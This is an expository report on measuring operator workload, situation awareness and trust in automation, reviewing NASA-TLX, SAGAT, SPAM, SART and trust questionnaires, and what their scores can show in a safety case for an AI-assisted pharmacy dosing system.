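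Professional operators have provided similar evidence. Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris (2018), in *Comparison of NASA-TLX scale, Modified Cooper-Harper scale and mean inter-beat interval*, had 27 Finnish fighter pilots each fly eight landing approaches in a simulator. The approaches began at different distances from the runway and lasted from about three and a half to six and a half minutes. During each approach, the pilots also had to deal with twenty extra tasks, such as warnings and radio calls. The researchers selected each pilot's best, average and worst approach. The sum of the six ratings averaged 14.9 for the best approaches, 33.5 for the average ones and 39.0 for the worst, and all the differences were statistically significant.

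The researchers grouped the approaches by performance, so this shows that pilots gave higher ratings when they flew badly, but not necessarily that they did so because the task was harder. Mansikka and colleagues acknowledge that pilots may have interpreted poor performance as high workload. Pilots also rate their own performance on one of the questionnaire's scales, which accounted for more than a quarter of the increase between the average and worst approaches.

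*Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026), a larger study from the same research group, examined whether fewer scales would be enough. It analysed ratings that 20 pilots gave after 716 simulated air combat missions. An average of mental demand, time pressure and frustration correlated at .83 with the raw score from all six scales. Adding performance and effort raised the correlation to .98, so leaving out physical demand made little difference.

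These correlations are inflated because the full score includes the ratings used in the shorter ones. If the six ratings were equally variable and unrelated, an average of three would still correlate with the average of all six at √(3/6) = .71, and an average of five at √(5/6) = .91. The study supports a shorter questionnaire for pilots in simulators that do not move, but it had no separate measure of workload or performance, so it cannot show whether either version is valid. Mansikka and Virtanen recommend comparing the shorter version with physiological and performance measures.

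The experiment by Babaei and colleagues is the most direct challenge to the claim that scores rise with task difficulty. They asked 98 people to type sentences online with a single key. Blocks of letters lit up in turn, and participants pressed the space bar when the one they needed was lit. Each block stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. People needed 11.8 steps per character in the hard version and 5.6 in the easy one, which suggests that they missed the block they needed much more often in the hard version. Yet the average workload score was 48 for the hard version and 52 for the easy one, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all participants, the correlation between workload and typing speed was only −.23.

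This may be partly because the hard version was not much harder in practice. Each of its steps took half as long, so typing a character took about 5.9 seconds, compared with 5.6 in the easy version. People may have noticed their typing pace, which was similar in both versions, and cared little about the extra steps. Each participant also saw only one version. Hart and Staveland had warned that people judge a task against their own similar experiences, and may each choose a different comparison unless researchers supply one.

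An applicant often tests a new system with one group of operators and compares their scores with another group's, or with scores from published studies. If the NASA-TLX can detect a difference only when the same people experience both designs, a single trial of a new design is a poor test of whether its workload is acceptable. Hart also pointed out that when scores do not change, researchers can hardly ever tell whether the questionnaire missed a real change in workload or there was none to detect.

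### Other questionnaires and physiological measures

Agreement between the NASA-TLX and a second measure might resolve such doubts. In the pilot study, NASA-TLX scores had correlations of .65 to .90 with the modified Cooper-Harper scale, on which pilots give a single rating. In the typing experiment, they had a correlation of only .23 with the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, which has 17 questions about specific mental processes.

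These results can be reconciled. The same person records an overall impression on both pilot scales within minutes, so the scores are likely to agree even if that impression is wrong. The Multiple Resources Questionnaire asks how much a task required processes such as recognising faces or judging tone of voice, most of which have nothing to do with typing. Babaei and colleagues conclude that the two questionnaires probably measure different things. That is a good reason not to treat their scores as interchangeable, but it does not show which, if either, measures workload.

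Physiological measures avoid the problem of shared impressions and can also record short peaks. Heart rate usually rises with mental effort, so the time between heartbeats shortens. Mansikka and colleagues recorded an average of 852 milliseconds between beats at rest, 730 during the pilots' best approaches, 683 during the average ones and 678 during the worst. The measure clearly separated flying from resting, and the best approaches from the others. But the difference of about 5 milliseconds between the average and worst approaches was well within the margin of error, and heartbeat intervals did not correlate with the workload ratings.

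One possible explanation is that some pilots stopped trying harder during their worst approaches. This fits their effort ratings, which did not rise significantly between the average and worst approaches. If so, both measures may have been accurate, with the heart measure reflecting effort that had levelled off and the ratings reflecting a worse experience. An applicant who used only one of the two measures would have missed this possibility.

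Other signals have similar problems. Researchers usually interpret low heart-rate variability or strong beta waves (fast brain waves measured by an electroencephalogram) as signs of high workload. Matthews and colleagues describe simulations of nuclear control rooms and unmanned vehicles in which harder tasks always raised workload ratings and changed at least one physiological signal. But the signal that changed depended on the task, and sometimes heart-rate variability rose or beta activity fell, the opposite of the usual pattern. Heat, body movement and, in real fighter aircraft, strong acceleration also affect physiological signals, and people differ so much at rest that researchers have to compare each person with their own baseline.

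A different approach is to give people a second task and see how much attention they have left for it. A driver might press a button whenever a tone sounds, and slower responses would suggest that driving leaves less attention to spare. But slower responses on bends could mean either that steering takes thought or that it occupies the driver's hands.

Matthews and colleagues see no reason to expect strong agreement among these methods, because a remembered experience, a bodily response and a delay in pressing a button have different immediate causes. An applicant should therefore choose the measure that bears on its claim. For instance, to show that pharmacists can handle an extra alert during a busy hour, the applicant could send extra alerts and time the responses.

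### Why workload and performance can part

Suppose a pharmacist needs two minutes to check an order properly, so she can check 30 an hour. At 15 orders an hour, checking takes half her time. At 28, it takes 93% of her time, but she may still catch every error, in which case her workload has nearly doubled with no change in her performance. At 40, she can check only 30 properly and has to skip or rush the other ten, a quarter of the total. A company that tested her at 28 orders an hour and counted only errors would not know how close she was to her limit, so a workload rating adds information while performance is still steady.

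Beyond the limit, the rating may no longer be useful. If the pharmacist skips ten of 40 orders an hour, she checks as many as she would at 30 and may report the same workload. If she stops checking thoroughly, she may report a lower one. Babaei and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Hancock and Matthews on how people monitor a task's demands and change their strategy to maintain the performance they want. They may work harder, to their own detriment, or settle for a less ambitious goal. Performance can also affect workload, because people who notice that they are failing may feel more heavily loaded.

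Researchers call this kind of divergence between workload and performance "dissociation". The term goes back at least to a 1988 paper by Yeh and Wickens, which Matthews and colleagues cite for a bias in ratings: they depend more on the number of tasks a person is doing than on whether those tasks compete for the same mental resources. Two tasks that both require looking at a screen interfere with each other more than one that requires looking and another that requires listening. A company could therefore replace three easy jobs with two that both need the pharmacist's visual attention, and see workload ratings fall while errors increase.

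Combining the NASA-TLX scales into one score can also hide a relationship with performance. In the twelve-minute vigilance task with 342 people, overall workload had almost no correlation with performance (−.01), but two of the separate scales were related to it. People who rated their own performance as poorer tended to perform worse (a correlation of −.42), and people who reported more effort tended to perform better (+.23). Both kinds of rating raise the workload score, so their opposite relationships with performance offset each other in the total.

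Overall workload had the expected negative relationship with performance on only four of the ten measures that Matthews and colleagues list. Own-performance ratings were related to actual performance on seven. A company that wants to predict errors from this questionnaire might do better to use the own-performance rating than the total score, but even a correlation of −.42 explains only 18% of the variance. Neither score was significantly related to performance on the two measures of simulated driving.

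A job in which very little happens can produce either a high or a low rating. Hart notes that people can find vigilance tasks of this kind extremely demanding, partly because of boredom. Someone who has stopped paying attention avoids that demand and may give a low rating.

### When automation lowers workload

Designers often add automation to reduce workload, so they may take a lower score as a sign of success. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis combining the results of many experiments on what happens as automation takes over more of a task. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise its conclusion that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works. When the automation fails, performance suffers more than it would with less automation,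 because people have lost situation awareness. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

If the effect applies to the drug system, low workload on an ordinary shift could go together with poor performance when the AI proposes a dangerous dose. The automation would cause the poor performance, not the low workload itself, because it would save the pharmacist effort but also leave her knowing less about the patients. A trial in which the AI made no mistakes would show the reduced effort but not the poorer performance.

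Whether the effect applies to experienced professionals is in dispute. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) considered the evidence for it in complex work to be weak. They tested expert operators on realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Experts may keep track of a plant in ways that students in a simple laboratory task do not. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning also question why design guidance still relies on models that rank systems by level of automation when the models' predictions are so doubtful.

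Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear study was not a proper test, because features of its simulation, measures and results limit what it can show. Their objection has some merit in principle, since finding no difference is strong evidence only if the study could have detected one. But Jamieson and Skraaning's criticism is also valid if the experiments in the meta-analysis mostly involved simpler work, because their average would then be a poor guide to what a trained crew will do.

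Given this dispute, it is risky for a safety case to borrow a result from either side. The meta-analysis cannot be used to predict how many more errors the drug company's pharmacists would miss with more automation, and a study of nuclear operators cannot show that pharmacists are immune to the effect. The company could instead test two versions of its system, one that proposes complete orders and one that only flags possible problems. It would plant wrong doses in both after a long run of correct ones, and record workload and the number of errors that pharmacists missed. Lower workload and more missed errors with the first version would show the trade-off in the company's own system.

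## Situation awareness probes and ratings: method and link with performance

The best-known measures of situation awareness are SAGAT, SPAM and SART. If automation leaves a pharmacist knowing less about her patients, the drug company could try to measure the loss with any of them. With SAGAT, it would stop a simulated shift and quiz her. With SPAM, it would quiz her while she works and time her answers. With SART, it would wait until the end and ask how well she thinks she understood the situation.

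### How SAGAT works

The study of army aviators used SAGAT, which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. In SAGAT, researchers freeze the simulation without warning, hide the displays, and then ask their questions.

The questions come from goal-directed task analysis, in which a researcher asks experienced operators what they are trying to achieve, breaks each goal into smaller ones, and lists the decisions each one requires. For every decision, the researcher works out what the operator has to perceive, understand and anticipate. In the control room with the automatic backup pump, one goal is to keep enough water in the tank, and one decision is whether to start the pump by hand. To make that decision, operators need to perceive whether the pump is running, understand whether the tank is losing more water than it gains, and anticipate when the level will become unsafe.

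Deciding what operators need to know can take a lot of work. For *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (2021), Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues reviewed about 200 articles, reports and air force manuals and listed 298 things a fighter pilot might need to know. Instructor pilots shortened the list, 61 combat-ready pilots rated the importance of each item, and eleven weapons instructors and test pilots settled the final version. Choosing the questions still takes judgement. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, cites criticism that the published instructions for goal-directed task analysis are ambiguous. Two teams could therefore write different questions for the same job.

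The same review sets out the recommended procedure. Operators first do three to five practice runs. During the test, researchers freeze the simulation at random at least two or three times per scenario, with three to six minutes between freezes and none in the first three minutes. Each freeze lasts no more than two minutes, during which the operator answers 10 to 15 questions. The researchers then mark the answers against the simulator's record of that moment. For questions about the future, they can run the simulation forward to see what would have happened.

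Suppose researchers freeze the control-room simulation just after the backup pump has failed to start. In this simplified example, they ask one operator six questions and count a water-level answer as correct if it is within five percentage points of the true level.

| Level | Question | Simulator's record | Operator's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the water level in the tank? | 62% | 60% | 1 |
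| Perception | Is the supply valve open? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Perception | Is the backup pump running? | No | Yes | 0 |
| Comprehension | Is the tank losing water faster than it gains it? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Comprehension | Is the level low enough that the backup pump should have started? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Projection | If nobody acts, will the level still be safe in ten minutes? | No | Yes | 0 |

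The operator scores 4 out of 6, or 67%. Both wrong answers probably come from one mistake: the operator knew that the pump should have started and assumed that it had. This mistake is the one that matters for the safety claim, but it is not visible in the total score. If the researchers had asked twelve questions and the operator had been wrong only about the pump, the score would have been 92%. Guessing also raises the total, because an operator who knew nothing would get two or three of the five yes-or-no questions right on average. An applicant that cites SAGAT should therefore report the average and, separately, the answers to the questions its claim depends on.

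### Timed answers and self-ratings

Francis Durso and his colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) partly because operators do not always need to remember what their displays show. An air traffic controller does not need to memorise an aircraft's call sign if she knows where to find it. In SPAM, researchers ask the operator questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible, and they measure how quickly the operator answers.

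Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tried SPAM, SAGAT and SART on twelve experienced air traffic control instructors. For SPAM, a phone rang at the controller's desk. When the controller picked up, a researcher asked, for example, which of two aircraft was lower or whether two aircraft would get in each other's way. The controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up and another four to answer. Researchers usually treat the time to pick up as a sign of workload and the time to answer as the measure of awareness.

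A pharmacist who has forgotten a patient's kidney results but can find them in three seconds would fail the SAGAT question and do well on SPAM. Which measure is better depends on the safety claim. If the system warns her to check the patient's kidney results, knowing where to find them may be enough. If she has to notice the danger without a warning, it may not be enough, because nothing would prompt her to look.

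In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate the situation and their own state, usually after the task. The standard version has ten ratings from 1 to 7, in three groups. Demand (D) is how unstable, variable and complex the situation was. Supply (S) is how alert and focused the person was, how they divided their attention and how much mental capacity they had to spare. Understanding (U) is how much information they had, how good it was and how familiar the situation seemed. The score is understanding minus the excess of demand over supply:

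SA = U − (D − S)

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) score is a person's rated understanding of the situation minus the difference between the demand on their attention and their supply of it. The score can range from −14 to 46. *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* (Salmon, Stanton and colleagues) reports a military planning exercise with 20 students. They averaged 13.5 for understanding, 13.9 for demand and 20.15 for supply, which gives an average score of 13.5 − (13.9 − 20.15) = 19.75.

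Because low demand raises the score, people can score well on SART without understanding much. Someone who rates understanding at 10, demand at 6 and supply at 20 scores 24, while someone who rates them at 18, 18 and 22 scores 22. The first person could be a pharmacist who found the shift easy because she did not notice how complicated the cases were. *Measuring Situation Awareness* also describes evidence for Kovesdi's suggestion that self-ratings reflect confidence, and notes that they can reflect workload and how well the task went. A favourable SART score is therefore poor evidence that an operator would have noticed a hidden fault.

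Salmon and colleagues compared SART with SAGAT and with interviews about key decisions. Participants received reports from simulated agents in the field and marked a digital map with buildings, routes, hostile areas and incidents such as a fire or a sniper. The researchers measured each map's accuracy by comparing it with an expert's. SAGAT scores correlated at .66 with map accuracy, while SART and the interviews did not correlate significantly with it. No two of the three methods correlated significantly with each other.

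This is evidence in favour of SAGAT, but the task was itself close to a test of SA. The SAGAT questions were about the locations of buildings and fires, and the participants' job was to mark buildings and fires on a map. With only 20 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .3 to .85. On average, participants placed 85% of the markers correctly but answered only 47% of the SAGAT questions correctly. They may have relied on the map to keep track of things they did not hold in mind.

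SAGAT and SART scores can even be negatively correlated. Salmon and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which air traffic controllers with higher SAGAT scores for comprehension and projection tended to rate their own understanding lower.

### Memory and interruption

Some critics argue that SAGAT measures memory more than awareness. Durso and colleagues note that controllers are sometimes surprisingly bad at answering SAGAT questions about information that is normally in front of them. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, examined 243 studies and concluded that SAGAT did not rely too heavily on memory, partly because scores did not appear to be related to people's working memory.

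This makes it unlikely that SAGAT mainly ranks people by memory ability. It is a less convincing answer to Durso and colleagues, because a controller with an excellent memory may see no point in memorising a number that is always on the screen.

Interruption is another concern. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in the 1990s that SAGAT questions can act as cues and change the awareness they are meant to measure. Endsley replied with evidence about performance and workload. None of the 11 studies that checked for harm from SAGAT found any, whereas 6 of the 15 SPAM studies did.

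Eleven studies without a significant effect do not prove that there was none, especially if the studies were small. Performance and workload can also stay the same while people's attention shifts. An operator who has just been asked whether the backup pump is running will probably look at it again before the next freeze. Asking about many other parts of the plant makes the hint less obvious but does not remove it. The applicant could check for this effect by making the pump fail both for crews who have had SAGAT questions and for crews who have not, then comparing their detection times.

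SPAM has a different weakness because it lets operators decide when to answer. They can postpone the question until they are less busy, so researchers learn least about the moments when awareness is most likely to fail. Operators can also look up the answer or trade accuracy for speed. According to Endsley, SPAM scores partly measure workload for these reasons.

Endsley also compared the methods' sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference in SA that the researchers had expected. Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT, 64% for SPAM and 73% for other questions answered during the task. The SAGAT figure covers only the 64 studies that closely followed the recommended procedure. Across all 152 SAGAT studies, it was 85.5%. An applicant that shortens the procedure, for example by asking all the questions at the end, should not cite the 94%.

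### The disputed correlation with performance

A measure can detect that one display keeps people better informed than another without predicting who will make mistakes. Endsley reported that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance about equally well, with average correlations of .46 and .41.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that these averages included only correlations that were positive and at least close to statistical significance. If a paper reported ten correlations and one was significant, Endsley counted the paper as evidence that SA predicts performance and used only that one correlation in the average.

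The median study had 24 participants. At that size, a correlation must be at least .27 to meet Endsley's looser standard of significance (p < .10, one-tailed). If SA had no relationship with performance, about one correlation in ten would still meet that standard by chance, and those would average about .36. An average of .46 among correlations selected for meeting it is therefore much weaker evidence of a link than it seems.

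Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the 46 papers that Endsley had used to assess prediction and analysed all 241 correlations reported in enough detail. The filter had excluded 124 of these. Including them lowered the average correlation from .46 to .29, and about 92% of the correlations were below .46.

Endsley applied the filter because "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures", which is true. Knowing how much fuel is left may have nothing to do with how smoothly a pilot lands, and including such pairs in an average makes SA look less useful than it is. But Endsley used statistical significance to decide which pairs were relevant, which guaranteed a favourable average. In a fair test, researchers would decide which pairs should be related before seeing the results.

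The analysis by Bakdash and colleagues partly tests this explanation. If the average were low mainly because of irrelevant pairs, correlations should differ a lot within the same paper, where some pairs would be relevant and others not. After allowing for chance, the researchers estimated that correlations varied about twice as much between papers as within them (standard deviations of .21 and .11). This is some evidence against Endsley's explanation, although some research teams may have chosen relevant measures throughout while others chose badly.

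Endsley and Sasangohar responded in 2025 by repeating the point about relevance and the average of .46. They did not address the objection that this average left out non-significant results. They also cited Endsley's finding that objective SA measures predicted performance in 89% of studies. One would expect about that percentage from a modest relationship. If the true correlation were .29, a study of 24 people would have a 41% chance of finding a given correlation significant. The chance of at least one significant result would be 79% with three independent correlations and 88% with four.

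The figure of .29 has weaknesses too. Bakdash and colleagues started from Endsley's list of papers instead of searching for all relevant studies, and researchers in ten of the papers had wrongly treated repeated measurements of the same people as independent. The figure may also still be too high, because researchers in 14 of the papers had tested another 139 correlations that they left out or described only as non-significant.

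*The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash et al., 2021), a meta-analysis based on a systematic search, covered 678 correlations between SA and performance from 77 papers and included ten measures of SA. The average correlation was .26, but individual correlations could plausibly range from −.15 to .60.

More recent reviews have not overturned this result. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, found a "moderate" positive association between SA and task performance. Psychologists often use that word for correlations from about .3 to .5, so the finding does not show which of the two sides is right. Of the seven influences on SA that the meta-analysis examined, type of task had the strongest association with SA, which is a reason not to compare SA scores from different kinds of work.

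*Measuring Situation Awareness* identifies 38 measures and recommends SAGAT as current best practice. It acknowledges that the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, and notes the criticism from Bakdash and colleagues, who objected to the way Endsley combined the data. It argues that independence is less of a concern because the reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers. This reasonably answers the suspicion that one laboratory produced all the favourable data, but it does not address Bakdash and colleagues' objection.

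SAGAT may well be the best of the 38 measures, since most of the others have little evidence behind them. But the best available measure of SA is not necessarily a good predictor of errors. Until someone publishes an analysis that selects relevant pairs in advance, .26 is a better starting point for an assessor than .46.

### What a correlation of .26 means

A correlation of .26 means that SA scores account for about 7% of the variance in performance. It can also be expressed as a probability. If SA and performance both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and have a straight-line relationship, the chance that someone above the median on SA is also above the median on performance is

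½ + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. For an r of .26 this is 58%, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Variance explained | Chance that a person above the median on SA is above it on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| .46 | Endsley, excluding non-significant results | 21% | 65% |
| .29 | Bakdash and colleagues, including them | 8% | 59% |
| .26 | The larger meta-analysis led by Bakdash | 7% | 58% |
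| .60 | Top of the plausible range in that meta-analysis | 36% | 70% |
| −.15 | Bottom of the same range | 2% | 45% |

Suppose pharmacists catch an average of 16 out of 20 planted errors, with a standard deviation of 2, and the company lets only those with above-average SA scores use the drug system. If the correlation between SA scores and errors caught is .26, the selected pharmacists will catch about 16.4 errors on average, so the selection would hardly make patients safer. Even with a correlation of .46, they would catch only about 16.7.

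The company also cannot assume that the correlation in its own setting is .26. The plausible range is wide enough that pharmacists with higher scores might catch considerably more errors than those with lower scores, or slightly fewer.

Imprecise measurement probably explains part of the weakness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found little evidence about the reliability of SAGAT. In one study of nursing students, the consistency of the answers (Cronbach's alpha) ranged from .37 to .72. Unreliable scores reduce a correlation according to the formula

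observed r = true r × √(reliability of SA score × reliability of performance score)

If the reliabilities of the two measures were .5 and .6, an observed correlation of .26 would imply a true correlation of about .47. This correction would help defend the theory that awareness matters for performance, but it would not help an applicant, because the applicant's evidence consists of the imprecise scores.

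The relationship between situation awareness and performance may also be curved. Mansikka and colleagues studied 39 F/A-18 pilots who flew simulated air combat missions in teams of four. After each mission, an instructor replayed it and paused at critical moments, and an interviewer asked the pilots what they had known at the time. The researchers compared the answers with the recording. Teams with more accurate awareness lost fewer aircraft and shot down more enemy aircraft, but each further gain in accuracy helped less. The researchers suggest this may be why earlier air combat studies, which assumed a linear relationship, found only weak ones.

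If other jobs follow the same pattern, differences among well-informed operators matter little, but an operator who has lost track of the situation is a serious danger. An applicant should then pay more attention to the lowest scores than to the average. However, the pilots may have known how the fight ended before they answered, so hindsight could have made the relationship look stronger than it was.

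A correlation across people also does not show what a design change would do. A clearer display might help every pharmacist know more and catch more errors, even if the best-informed pharmacists were no better than the rest at catching them. It could also raise SA without helping anyone catch more errors, even if the best-informed pharmacists did catch the most. The meta-analysis led by Bakdash concluded that interventions that improve SA may not meaningfully improve performance. A company that presents higher SA as the benefit of a new display should therefore show that people also make fewer mistakes with it.

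### Awareness scores and planted errors

Durso and colleagues' study of air traffic controllers came close to the test the drug company needs, because the researchers planted errors. In two of the five half-hour scenarios, people playing pilots repeated instructions incorrectly or failed to follow them. In one of the two, the controller also had an assistant, who deliberately entered wrong data. The researchers scored four errors in each scenario. On average, the controllers caught 50% of them when working alone and 54% with the assistant.

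The researchers then checked whether SA scores from the other three scenarios predicted how many errors each controller caught. None of the measures predicted this for controllers working alone. With the assistant present, the number of SAGAT questions about the current situation that controllers answered correctly explained 20% of the variance in errors caught. For SPAM, the useful measure was the time they took to pick up the phone, which explained 33%. Controllers who took longer caught more errors. Researchers usually interpret a slow pick-up as a sign of high workload, but these controllers may instead have been reluctant to take their eyes off the traffic.

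Awareness may still help people catch errors. There were only twelve controllers, and those who caught more errors alone did not catch more with the assistant (the correlation was −.18). With only four errors per scenario, luck has a large influence. A controller who catches half of all errors in the long run will catch exactly two out of four only 37.5% of the time. Even a perfect measure of SA could not predict such an unstable count well. The drug company would need to plant many more than four errors per pharmacist to find out whether its awareness scores predict how many errors pharmacists catch.

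Durso and colleagues also counted the control actions remaining at the end of each scenario, as a measure of how efficiently the controller had moved traffic. Controllers who correctly answered more SAGAT questions about the future had fewer actions left, while those who correctly answered more about the present had more left. Four controllers who did well on the present and poorly on the future averaged 24 remaining actions, compared with 8 for two controllers with the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest that controllers who concentrate on the present may plan ahead less.

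The groups had only four and two people, so this result is no more than a hint. If it is right, knowing the current situation well goes with catching errors in one test and with slower work in another. That would support Endsley's view that the kind of awareness has to match the kind of performance. It also shows why an applicant should choose both before the trial, rather than report whichever combination makes the design look good.

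### Inferring awareness from physiological signals

Operators of a real plant cannot freeze it to answer questions, so researchers have looked for signals that would indicate awareness during normal work. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared SAGAT scores with two kinds of brain measurement. Participants did several tasks at once in a computer simulation at three levels of difficulty, and in another condition they only monitored the automation. An index of engagement, based on electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings from 29 participants, predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers accounted for workload, difficulty, performance and differences between individuals. Blood oxygen in the brain, measured in 24 participants, did not correlate with SAGAT scores.

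A sensor meant to measure situation awareness (SA) might detect only how hard someone is working unless the analysis accounts for workload. Workload would be a poor substitute for SA in many people. In Endsley and colleagues' experiment with unmanned vehicles, SA fell on average as workload rose, but 30% of participants showed no correlation between SA and either of two workload measures.

Shen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors*, trained a statistical model on data from 31 people and six types of sensor to classify awareness as high or low. They used answers to questions during freezes as the correct labels. On data it had not seen, the model did better than both guessing and always giving the same answer for perception and comprehension, but for projection it was not significantly better than always giving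 the same answer. EEG contributed the most, followed by eye tracking.

The failure at projection is a serious limitation for safety, because an overseer often has to step in before the harm is visible. Operators can also be engaged without knowing what is happening. Those at Three Mile Island were working hard on the wrong problem, and they might have scored very well on an index of engagement. Researchers develop these models to reproduce answers to SAGAT-style questions, so a successful model would give an applicant a more convenient way to obtain a score that is itself only weakly related to performance.

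Eye tracking may be useful even if it does not measure SA. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes studies in which eye movements did not correlate with direct measures of SA but were more closely related to performance than those measures. An applicant can test directly whether where people look predicts which errors they catch.

Festa and colleagues also reported that people's SAGAT scores, which do not depend on sensors, were about half as high when they only monitored the automation as when they did the tasks themselves. A company making a claim about the situation awareness of someone who approves an AI system's decisions should therefore not use scores from people who did the work by hand.

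## Trust scales and reliance on automation

The drug company's pharmacists rated their trust in the system at 5.8 out of 7. Suppose they used the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS), which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues call it by far the most common trust questionnaire in research on people and AI (*To Trust or Distrust AI*, 2025). To judge whether the pharmacists will stop wrong doses, an assessor needs to know how the scale produces a 5.8 and whether people who trust a system more also accept more of its mistakes.

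### Building and scoring the TIAS

Jian, Bisantz and Drury built the scale from everyday language instead of a theory of trust. People rated how closely words related to trust or distrust, and the researchers used cluster analysis to group similar words. They then wrote 12 statements about a system based on these groups.

Their paper doesn't explain how the words became statements. According to the *Trust in Automation* entry in the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University catalogue of questionnaires for human–robot interaction, it is also unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements. The database's expert reviewers gave the paper six points out of 13. Among other things, they found no definition of trust, no reliability figure and no test of validity. Other researchers have since done some of the missing work.

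People answer each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements express distrust, so researchers who want a single score reverse those ratings by subtracting them from 8. One pharmacist's answers might look like this:

| No. | Statement, in short | Her rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is deceptive | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | It is underhanded | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | I am suspicious of it | 3 | 5 |
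| 4 | I am wary of it | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | It will cause harm | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | I am confident in it | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | It provides security | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | It has integrity | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | It is dependable | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | It is reliable | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | I can trust it | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | I am familiar with it | 6 | 6 |

Her points add up to 70, and 70 / 12 = 5.8.

Two of the statements are awkward for a safety case. One lowers the score of anyone who is wary of the system, though a pharmacist who checks a machine's doses ought to be wary of it. The other, the last statement, raises the score of anyone who is familiar with the system. Someone whose answer to it rose from 1 to 7 during a trial, with no change in any other answer, would gain half a point of "trust" by getting to know the system.

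### Trust and distrust

Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because ratings of the two correlated at −.95 to −.96. But the ratings were of words, which seldom suggest both trust and distrust, even though a person can have both attitudes towards the same system.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the statements themselves. They showed 1,485 US adults two short videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system behaved well and the other badly. The bad car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the bad chatbot got basic facts wrong, for example saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants completed the TIAS with "AI" in place of "system".

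The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed number of underlying attitudes accounts for the correlations among people's answers. On one index of fit, where .95 or more is good, the model with one attitude scored .887 and the model with two scored .952. On another, where a good score is below .06, the two-attitude model did better than the one-attitude model (.103 against .157) but was still too high. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting two averages, one for the five distrust statements, without reversing their scores, and one for the other seven statements.

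The pharmacist in the table would then score 5.9 for trust and 2.2 for distrust. A colleague who gave 7 to every trust statement and averaged 3.8 on the distrust statements would have the same single score as the pharmacist, 5.8. The colleague is completely confident in the system and also fairly suspicious of it, which can't be seen from the single score.

The second factor may be partly an effect of wording. All the distrust statements are negative, and people may answer negative statements differently whatever they are about. McGrath and colleagues, in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), also found two factors but could not rule out this explanation. Scharowski and colleagues point out that positive emotions correlated moderately with trust but only weakly with distrust, whereas the correlations would be the same size if trust and distrust were exact opposites. But the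 same pattern would appear if respondents tended to rate everything highly. The company can report both scores without extra work and without settling whether they reflect two attitudes or one.

### Scales built from theory

For a questionnaire published in 2019, Körber defined trust as a user's willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions, in the expectation that the system will do something that matters to the user, whether or not the user can monitor it or step in. The questionnaire's 19 statements cover the system's competence and predictability, the user's familiarity with similar systems, the developers' intentions, the user's general attitude to automation, and trust itself.

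This range can help explain a high score. One pharmacist may trust the drug system because she has seen it work, and another because she believes its developers take her well-being seriously. Only the first pharmacist's trust is based on how well the system proposes doses.

The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* entry gives Körber's paper eight points out of 13, including one for reliability and one for validity. Agreement with another questionnaire is enough to earn the validity point, even if the scale has not been shown to predict behaviour. Körber added two of the 19 items after completing the analysis, so the original tests did not cover them.

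A 2021 review found 30 trust questionnaires. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, believe that the better ones are converging on a shared account of trust. Even so, two scales with "trust" in their names may measure different things. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared the TIAS with a scale that Chancey and colleagues had adapted to fit a theory of trust, and concluded that the two scales measure distinct constructs. A score from one scale is therefore not a suitable benchmark for a score from another.

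### Positive bias and altered wording

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that the original TIAS skews people's answers towards the positive end. They also found at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered. If this bias raised the pharmacists' 5.8, comparing that score with the midpoint of the scale or any other fixed mark is misleading. Comparing two designs is safer, because the bias should affect both scores, but not if the scores are so close to 7 that there is no room for a difference.

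The order of the statements may bias the answers, since everyone reads five unfavourable statements about the system before the first favourable one. The company could test for this by giving half of its pharmacists the statements in random order.

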